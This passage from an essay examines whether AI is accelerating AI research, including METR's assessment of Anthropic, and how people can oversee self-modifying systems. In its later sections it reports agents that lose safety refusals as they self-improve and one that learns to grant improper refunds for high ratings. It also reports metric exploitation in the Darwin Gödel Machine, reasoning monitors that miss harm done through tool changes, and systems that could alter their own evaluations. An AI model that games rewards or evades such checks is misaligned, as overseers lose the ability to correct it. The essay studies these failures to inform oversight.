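The economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang studied this gap outside the AI companies. As MIT Sloan reported in September 2026, they found that AI had raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, and downloads had not risen to match. Code quality may partly explain the difference. METR found in March 2026 that maintainers would have rejected roughly half of recent agents' solutions that had passed a benchmark's tests.

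These results are closer to Kwa's estimate than they appear. If 2.8 times as much coding produces 1.3 times as many releases, and that relationship holds, then eight times as much coding would produce about 1.7 times as many. This is only a rough extrapolation, since the 180 per cent increase in coding is the top of a range and app releases are not research results. But it shows that finished work can still speed up considerably when much of the increase in coding doesn't carry through to it.

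Controlled trials provide weaker evidence that AI speeds up programming. In early 2025, METR had experienced open-source developers do some tasks with AI and others without it, and the tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI. When METR (2026) repeated the experiment later in 2025, AI reduced the time taken by an estimated 18 per cent for some of the original developers and 4 per cent for new recruits. Both estimates are compatible with no improvement. METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger, because the developers and tasks that dropped out of the experiment may have been those AI would have helped most.

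People's own estimates are much higher. In another survey, which METR (2026) published in May, workers typically said that AI made them three times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR had expected the speed estimates to be higher. The difference makes sense if AI lets people do more of their least important tasks.

None of these studies measures progress in AI itself. For that, someone has to look inside a company that builds it.

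### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR did this between 12 August and 29 October 2026 and published the results on 5 November. Anthropic gave METR's researchers data on computing power, algorithms and unreleased models. The researchers also interviewed about fifteen Anthropic staff, according to the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes the report at length.

The main measurement used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. Since October 2025, the company's models have gained points on it 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR judges that Anthropic now improves its models at "well-specified tasks" about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

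METR's estimate relies partly on models the public has not seen. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training three of them between July and October. Anthropic had estimated 1.7 in the documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model, and METR's estimate is higher because it includes the newer models.

METR is confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in the computing power used for training. It attributes about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI, though Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that this figure is very uncertain. If the figure is right, AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast.

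This is the best evidence for premise 5. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration. METR also concluded that Anthropic's August risk report understated the acceleration. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), Anthropic had said in that report that its research was significantly faster with AI but probably not yet twice as fast.

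The acceleration may be smaller than METR estimates, because the index favours tasks that a computer or a language model can grade, and progress on messier work may have been slower. Anthropic's earlier growth may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent change look larger. For example, if a company's models gained 15 points a year and then 28.5, the ratio is 1.9. But if the earlier rate would have been 19 without bad luck, the ratio would be only 1.5. On the other hand, METR could be underestimating the acceleration, since some of the research that AI now does may not have produced results yet.

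Readers cannot check most of this for themselves, because Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information and removed the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. But he said that explaining exactly what drives the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. He also promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks.

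Scripps News reports that METR does not accept payment for its work, though AI companies give it access to their models. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when the assessment came out, and investors might welcome evidence of rapid progress. But the company had published lower figures than METR's, so it does not seem to have been exaggerating.

### Other explanations for the acceleration

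Progress sped up before AI could have done much of the research. The research institute Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four capability measures it examined, and linked it to reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. People invented this method, and it is an example of how one good idea can speed up progress for a while without feedback from the models' programming ability. METR likewise says that causes other than AI probably played a large part in Anthropic's acceleration in late 2025.

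Anthropic's models also made a sudden jump in spring 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd considered whether the model was just bigger, since it cost about five times as much to use. A company that trains a much larger model than usual gets some of its future progress early, which it cannot keep doing. He thought it less likely that AI had made Anthropic's researchers much more productive. METR, which had access to the company's figures on computing power, later ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. Todd has since extrapolated from Anthropic's data that Claude could be leading the company's research by mid-2027.

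The writer Ramez Naam is more sceptical. In *Where's the "Intelligence Explosion"?* (September 2026), he interprets the results of OpenAI's models on real research tasks as flat. Such results are a useful check on benchmark scores, because a model could improve quickly at well-specified problems but hardly at all at the open-ended ones that matter for research. But he wrote before METR's assessment came out, and testing a model alone may miss much of its value to the people who work with it.

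Other sceptics argue that experiments and hardware limit how fast capabilities grow. Suppose a company can test a new training method only by running it on most of its chips for a month. However quickly an AI writes the code, the company can run only about twelve of these tests a year. The AI could choose better tests, or find smaller ones that predict the result, but that would require good judgement about research as well as skill at programming.

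Reports from Anthropic's staff suggest what such a limit might look like. In informal polls, people who used the most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, twice the figure they had given for an earlier model a few months before. METR treats these answers as very weak evidence. Even if they were right, the overall speed-up could be only 1.9 times, which is what the formula for bottlenecks gives for a twelvefold gain on 52 per cent of the work. A sixfold gain on the same share would give about 1.76 times, and an infinite gain only 2.08.

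If this picture is right, Anthropic's acceleration should level off soon, however good its models become at programming. METR saw no sign of a serious bottleneck in algorithms, data or computing power over the next twelve months, so it thinks progress could accelerate further. It is not confident, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as more information came in, and Anthropic redacted the analysis. Measurements over the next year could help decide between these views. If progress stays near twice its old rate, that would suggest a bottleneck, but a rise to four or five times the old rate would be hard to explain without feedback.

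### Faster labour or a new way of thinking

Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up their research mainly by assisting them. As METR understands it, AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training entirely by itself, though researchers described signs that this could change soon. This looks most like the third of Yudkowsky's stages, in which the AI does much of the work but the programmers still have most of the ideas. Anthropic also says that Claude "led" 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. That may be a move towards the fourth stage, but Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind these figures, and people still supervised the work.

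Whether this counts as strong self-improvement depends on what we count as the improver. A company and its models together are getting better at making models, so the combined system is improving itself. Claude alone does not decide what to change about itself and then make the change, and the agents that edit their own scaffolds do so on a much smaller scale.

None of the measurements shows that a new cognitive algorithm is responsible. A company that could hire ten thousand competent programmers overnight would also merge more code and run more experiments, even if they all thought like the programmers it already had. Models work quickly, do not get tired and can run in many copies at once, which may be enough to explain what METR found. The models may well use algorithms for code that people lack, but we cannot tell that from a rise in benchmark scores.

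Premise 5 is therefore better supported than the claims about specialised algorithms, and largely independent of them. Skill at programming does seem to speed up AI development, at least in one company, and ordinary work done faster could produce that effect without specialised algorithms. It is still unknown whether the effect will compound.

It would help to know what kinds of improvements the models find. If they mostly find changes that Anthropic's engineers would have found with more time, the company has gained labour. If they often find changes that good engineers miss even after a long search, and that work for reasons the engineers struggle to follow, there is a serious possibility that the models understand code differently from humans. Anthropic may already have records that would answer this, but publishing them would reveal exactly what is driving its speed-up, which it has chosen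 not to disclose.

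## What people can still check

If Anthropic's records showed that a model's improvements worked for reasons its engineers could not follow, the engineers would still have to decide whether to use them. Using them could be reasonable. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone knew how it worked, because they could see that it was effective.

Someone overseeing a self-modifying model can check its *results*, its *reasoning*, and the *changes* it makes to itself. Suppose a model sets itself thousands of exercises on how programs use memory, retrains itself on them, and then rewrites a company's memory-handling code. An engineer can check the new code, the reasoning that led the model to write it that way, and the retraining, which will affect everything the model does from now on.

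### Results that are easier to check than to find

Most people would need several minutes to find two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051, but they can check that 83 × 97 works with a single multiplication. The check is the same whether the person who found the answer tried every divisor in turn or noticed that 8,051 is 90² − 7².

A machine-checked proof has the same advantage on a much larger scale. Each step must follow from earlier ones by a fixed rule, and a fairly short program can confirm that it does, as one did for the seL4 kernel. Rice's theorem rules out a procedure that judges every possible program correctly, but people can still check a proof they are given about a particular program. An AI might find an invariant by a kind of perception that no person shares, and its checked proof would still be as reliable as a human one.

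The proof is only as useful as its specification, as with the sorting program that always returned an empty list. An AI could help by finding similarly absurd programs that satisfy a draft specification, but a person still has to recognise that they are absurd. Nobody can prove that a specification captures what people want, because their wishes are not in a formal language until someone translates them into one.

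Most software has no formal specification, so people check it with tests, which can also be wrong. SWE-bench Verified, one of the benchmarks that guided the Darwin Gödel Machine, gives an agent a real fault to repair and then tests the repair. OpenAI released it in 2024, after software developers had screened the problems. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4 per cent of them had tests that rejected correct solutions.

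That is 82 problems. The share of flawed tests among all 500 problems is probably lower, because a test that rejects right answers makes a problem look hard. But those 82 alone make up 16 per cent of the set, and people had approved every one of them. Tests can also pass solutions that a project's maintainers would reject. Both kinds of error matter more when an agent modifies itself, because the search keeps whatever scores well, even if the agent has exploited the metric, as in one run of the Darwin Gödel Machine.

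### More code than people can read

Checking can also fail because there is too much to check. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that engineers should use AI to double their output within a year. The study measured output in pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program that colleagues normally review before accepting. The data covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026.

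The company roughly reached its target after ten months. By then its label for AI-written work was on about 90 per cent of pull requests. The number of pull requests had grown to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers had grown only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The review process changed as follows:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By the end |
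|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

This does not seem to have harmed the company so far. The share of changes that developers later reversed fell slightly, and in the days after an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but add that these measures miss security incidents, hidden defects and code that is getting harder to maintain. The study also covered only one company, which had an unlimited budget for AI tools.

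The reviewers in the study had too much code to review, but nothing in the study suggests that they found it alien. If that is typical, people may stop examining most AI-written code long before any AI thinks about programs in a way they cannot follow. It would then be hard for them to notice when one did.

The rewrite of Bun, a program for running JavaScript, is a more extreme case. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, describes moving it from the programming language Zig to Rust. He discloses that he works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and that he used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 for much of the job. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, parallel agents rewrote 535,496 lines of Zig in about two days. Each piece of work went through two reviews meant to find fault before the agents submitted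 it. The result did not compile at first, and Claude spent about 12 hours fixing some 1,600 errors.

The port took 11 days and added more than a million lines of code. Reading them all at 500 lines an hour would take 2,000 hours, or about a year of full-time work. Sumner, quoted in Willison (2026), says he instead spent most of the 11 days watching the agents' workflows and reading their outputs for problems. When he found one, he had Claude change the process that had produced it. He also relied on a test suite that did not depend on the programming language and contained a million assertions (individual checks).

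Sumner mostly supervised the process and checked samples of its output. That was reasonable here because the old program determined what the new one should do, and the tests existed before the port began. When a model writes a new kind of program, its supervisor has no old program to compare it with and no existing tests.

### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero knows

When a result is hard to check directly, it helps to know why the system chose it. Chess is a good test of whether people can learn unfamiliar reasons. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero became far stronger than any person by playing against itself, without learning from human games. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues searched its network for ideas that human players do not use, and tried to teach them to four grandmasters who had all won world championship titles (*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer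 in AlphaZero*, 2025).

AlphaZero explores many ways in which a game might continue and prefers one of them. The researchers compared the network's activity along the preferred line with its activity along worse ones. They looked for a short list of weights **v** such that

**v** · **z**⁺ ≥ **v** · **z**⁻

at every step, where **z**⁺ is the activity on the preferred line and **z**⁻ the activity on a worse one. Such a **v** picks out something that AlphaZero's better plans have more of, and each one was a candidate concept.

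Many candidates were useless or already familiar. To filter them, the researchers took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the same moves as the final one. They trained it on example positions and checked whether it improved on new ones. This removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates. They then dropped 27.1 per cent of the remainder, because patterns from human games accounted for these about as well as patterns from AlphaZero's own games. Out of 1,000 candidates, 17 or 18 would survive both stages.

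Each grandmaster tried puzzles based on three or four of the surviving concepts, saw AlphaZero's solutions with no explanation in words, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

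Together they improved from 25 to 47 per cent. They did better on eight of the 13 concepts, the same on three and worse on two.

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a sensible square. AlphaZero first moved it elsewhere, provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then withdrew the bishop to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakened Black's king just enough to justify giving up White's queen a few moves later. Strong players know each of these ideas, but they had not combined them in this way. A grandmaster described another plan based on the same concept as useful but "not natural".

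Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept. It had only four participants and no comparison group. Seeing AlphaZero's solutions may simply have prompted the participants to look for stranger moves. Still, it is encouraging that people could pick up some of a machine's ideas from a few examples, even when nobody could put them into words.

Other details of the study are less encouraging for oversight. The grandmasters were among the best players in the world and the researchers had selected the concepts for being teachable, yet the grandmasters still missed about half the puzzles. They also learned to agree with AlphaZero, whereas an overseer needs to know when to disagree. Researchers could test this ability by including puzzles in which the machine's plan is subtly wrong and seeing whether the players notice.

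### Reading a model's own account

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and people can read it without examining the model's internals. This reasoning may not describe the real computation. Claude, for example, said it had added two numbers by carrying the one, but it had used a different method. Written reasoning is more reliable when a task is too long for the model to complete without it, because the writing is then part of the computation. But developers cannot count on this check to last. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that its newest model's written reasoning was harder to monitor than that of earlier models.

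Such monitoring can miss harmful responses. *SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) let AI personal assistants modify their own standing instructions, memory procedures or tools as they worked. The researchers then built a monitor to stop harmful responses by reading the written reasoning of assistants based on one model, Kimi K2.5. It caught 56 of 79 harmful responses and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones.

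The monitor caught about 90 per cent of the harmful responses when the assistants had changed their instructions or memory, but only 55 per cent when they had changed their tools. A flawed tool does its damage when it runs, and the reasoning beforehand can look harmless. A monitor could miss an algorithm in the weights for the same reason, and engineers would have no readable tool code to inspect afterwards.

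### Agents that become less safe as they improve

If checking an AI's result and reasoning isn't enough, people can examine the change it made to itself. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) tests how self-improvement affects an agent's safety. It uses *misevolution* to mean self-improvement that goes wrong in ways nobody intended.

One agent, built on a large Qwen programming model, worked through three rounds of ordinary software problems and wrote down the strategies that had helped. Before this, it refused 99.4 per cent of requests for harmful code. With access to its notes, it refused only 54.4 per cent, and the share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 0.6 to 20.6 per cent. Telling the agent to treat its notes as references instead of rules raised refusals to 66.9 per cent.

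Another system searched for the best sequence of steps for solving programming exercises. The resulting method made three separate attempts and combined them into a final answer. Refusals fell from 36.3 to 5.6 per cent, even though these steps sound harmless. Shao and colleagues traced part of the problem to the final step, which favoured detailed solutions. For a malicious request, the most detailed solution could also be the most harmful.

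Models that trained on data they had generated themselves also became less safe in every case, even when the data contained nothing harmful. Some were small base models with little safety training to lose. Extra safety training afterwards raised the share of safe responses from one of them only from 59.5 to 62.75 per cent, still below its level before it trained on its own data.

These comparisons show that safety fell, but not which change caused each failure. Das and colleagues tried to get closer to the cause by running each self-modifying assistant alongside a copy that could not modify itself. The self-modifying assistants completed 47 per cent of the final tasks, compared with 36 per cent for the copies. They also failed 316 of 720 safety tests, while the copies failed none.

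The zero is misleading because the researchers searched for tests that the unmodified copies of the assistant would pass and the modified ones would fail. Across all the tests they tried, the modified copies failed 1,105 times out of 3,435 (32 per cent) and the unmodified ones 833 times (24 per cent). This difference is much smaller than in the selected tests, but too large to be chance.

*Practice Makes Unsafe* (2026) found a similar pattern in agents that save reusable skills when some of their tasks were malicious. Saving skills made the agents more useful in 15 of 21 combinations of agent and method, and more harmful on malicious tasks in 17. An agent that succeeds at a task may save an unsafe step along with the useful procedure. All 21 combinations produced some unsafe skills, but only 15 of the combinations caused harm in a new session, because the agent first had to find the skill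 again and use it.

Most of the changes these agents made to themselves were notes, tools and procedures that a person could read, and none was a new cognitive algorithm. Reading the changes would sometimes have been enough to catch a problem. For example, one assistant wrote a tool that removed private details only if the caller asked it to, and a careful reviewer would probably have objected. But the same reviewer might well have approved the three attempts, because the harm came from how an ordinary step interacted with malicious requests. Such side effects would be even harder to foresee in a change to the weights.

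### Why an old evaluation may not cover a new version

An evaluation samples the behaviour of one version of a system. Shao and colleagues followed some of their agents over time and found that safety declined gradually in self-training but could also collapse. A customer-service agent that learned from its memory stayed stable for 50 rounds of simulated conversations. In the next ten, it granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating for it. The agent learned that refunds earned good ratings, and by round 60 its safety had collapsed. It would have passed evaluations at the start and at round 50.

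Small risks also add up. If each change has a 1 per cent chance of introducing a serious fault that the tests miss, and the chances are independent, then the chance of at least one such fault after 100 changes is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63.

Repeating the evaluation after every change would catch some faults, provided the system cannot alter the evaluation. Zhang and colleagues did not let their hyperagents alter it, but they point out that a fully self-referential system should, in principle, be able to. If it did, people could learn little by comparing its scores with those of earlier versions. Some evaluators have begun to test for misevolution directly. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), a technical report on the risks of leading models, includes experiments on agents that accumulate memories and tools.

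### Trusting a successor

A self-modifying system has to make the same judgement as its human reviewers. Its successor is meant to think better than it does, so it cannot predict everything the successor will do. If it could, the successor would offer little beyond speed. In 2013, Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described a mathematical obstacle that arises when such a system requires proof.

Call the system's axioms and rules of proof T. The system acts only when T proves that the action is safe. It is considering a successor that follows the same rule but is much better at finding proofs. It would like to reason like this:

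1. The successor will act only if T proves that the action is safe.
2. Whatever T proves is true.
3. Therefore, whatever the successor does will be safe.

The system cannot prove step 2. The mathematician Martin Löb showed in a 1955 paper that if T proves "if T proves P, then P", then T already proves P. If T could prove step 2 for every statement, it could prove it for 0 = 1, and by Löb's theorem it would then also prove that 0 = 1. A consistent system therefore cannot prove in general that its own proofs are reliable.

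The theorem has a short proof, which uses a sentence that refers to itself. Let L be the sentence "If T proves L, then P", and assume that T proves "If T proves P, then P". The following argument can be carried out within T. Suppose that T proves L. Because T can check its own proofs, it also proves that it proves L. Combining this with L gives a proof of P, so P is true by the assumption. This shows that if T proves L, then P. That sentence is L, so T has now proved L. T therefore also proves that it proves L, and combining this with L gives a proof of P.

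The system could still approve a successor that used weaker axioms, if T were strong enough to prove those axioms reliable. But the successor's own successor would need still weaker axioms, so each generation could prove less than the one before. The system could also verify the successor's actions one at a time, but then it would gain little from the successor's better judgement. Later research on systems that reason with probabilities avoids the contradiction, though it has not yet led to a practical self-modifying AI.

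The obstacle doesn't affect the agents built so far, because they test their changes instead of requiring proof. It also doesn't stop a person from deciding that T is reliable and approving the successor. But the person is then relying on a judgement that T cannot prove, and if T is wrong, proofs within T may not reveal the error.

### Using the new faculty to check

An optimist could reply that a specialised faculty for code is what overseers need. If an AI could find invariants as easily as people see edges, it could write proofs for ordinary software like those for the seL4 kernel, and people would have to trust only the proof checker and the specification. It might also find the faulty tests in a benchmark, or the tool that failed to remove private details.

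An AI with a good sense for the structure of programs might also help people interpret a network's weights. It might recognise a method like the circular one for modular addition much sooner than Nanda's group did, and describe it in terms that people understand. People could then test the description by removing parts of the network, as that group did.

This is a serious argument, because checking an explanation is often easier than finding one. But a correct explanation of a large network might be too long for anyone to read. An AI checker might also miss the same errors as the system it checks, especially if one is a copy of the other. The Bun port moved so fast that the two reviewers of each change must have been models too, and if they were copies of the same model, their reviews were not independent.

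How much people can check also depends on how the system changes itself. Suppose it adds a separate module that examines programs and sends the rest of the system a list of likely faults. Engineers could test the module on programs with known faults, limit what it can send, compare the system's behaviour with and without it, and remove it if something went wrong. If the system gained the same ability by retraining all its weights, the new algorithm would probably be hard to separate from everything else it had learned.

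Ren and colleagues describe the success-story algorithm, which Schmidhuber developed in the 1990s. It backtracks through a system's changes to itself and undoes those that have not led to a lasting increase in the rate of reward. A similar record of changes would help human overseers, but they would have to judge the changes by more than reward, since an unsafe shortcut can earn a high reward.

A separate module can still be unsafe or hard to understand. The tool that left private details in place was a separate piece of code, and a module for perceiving programs could be a neural network that nobody understands. A search guided only by scores may also select a design whose parts are hard to separate if it works slightly better. Developers who want changes they can inspect will probably have to require this and accept some loss of performance.

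### What developers' policies require

The leading developers' published policies mostly cover what whole models can do. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lists AI self-improvement among the risks the company tracks. It requires safeguards before OpenAI releases a model that reaches the "High" level, and also during development if a model reaches "Critical". Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also sets thresholds for a model's ability to do AI research.

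Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026 around public roadmaps and risk reports. Semafor reported at the time that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. The new policy therefore depends heavily on how good the risk reports are.

METR reviewed the part of Anthropic's February report on automated research. It agreed that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research in any field, but found that the report's evidence was not enough to show this. Anthropic had relied partly on a small survey of its staff, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". The report also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before it could do all of that research. METR accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

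Policies like these suit a company that trains a new model every few months and can evaluate it before release. They work less well for an agent like the Darwin Gödel Machine, which edits only its scaffold and so never produces a new model that would trigger another evaluation. A policy for such agents would have to specify which changes make a new version, who can approve them, and how long the developer must keep the old version as a backup.
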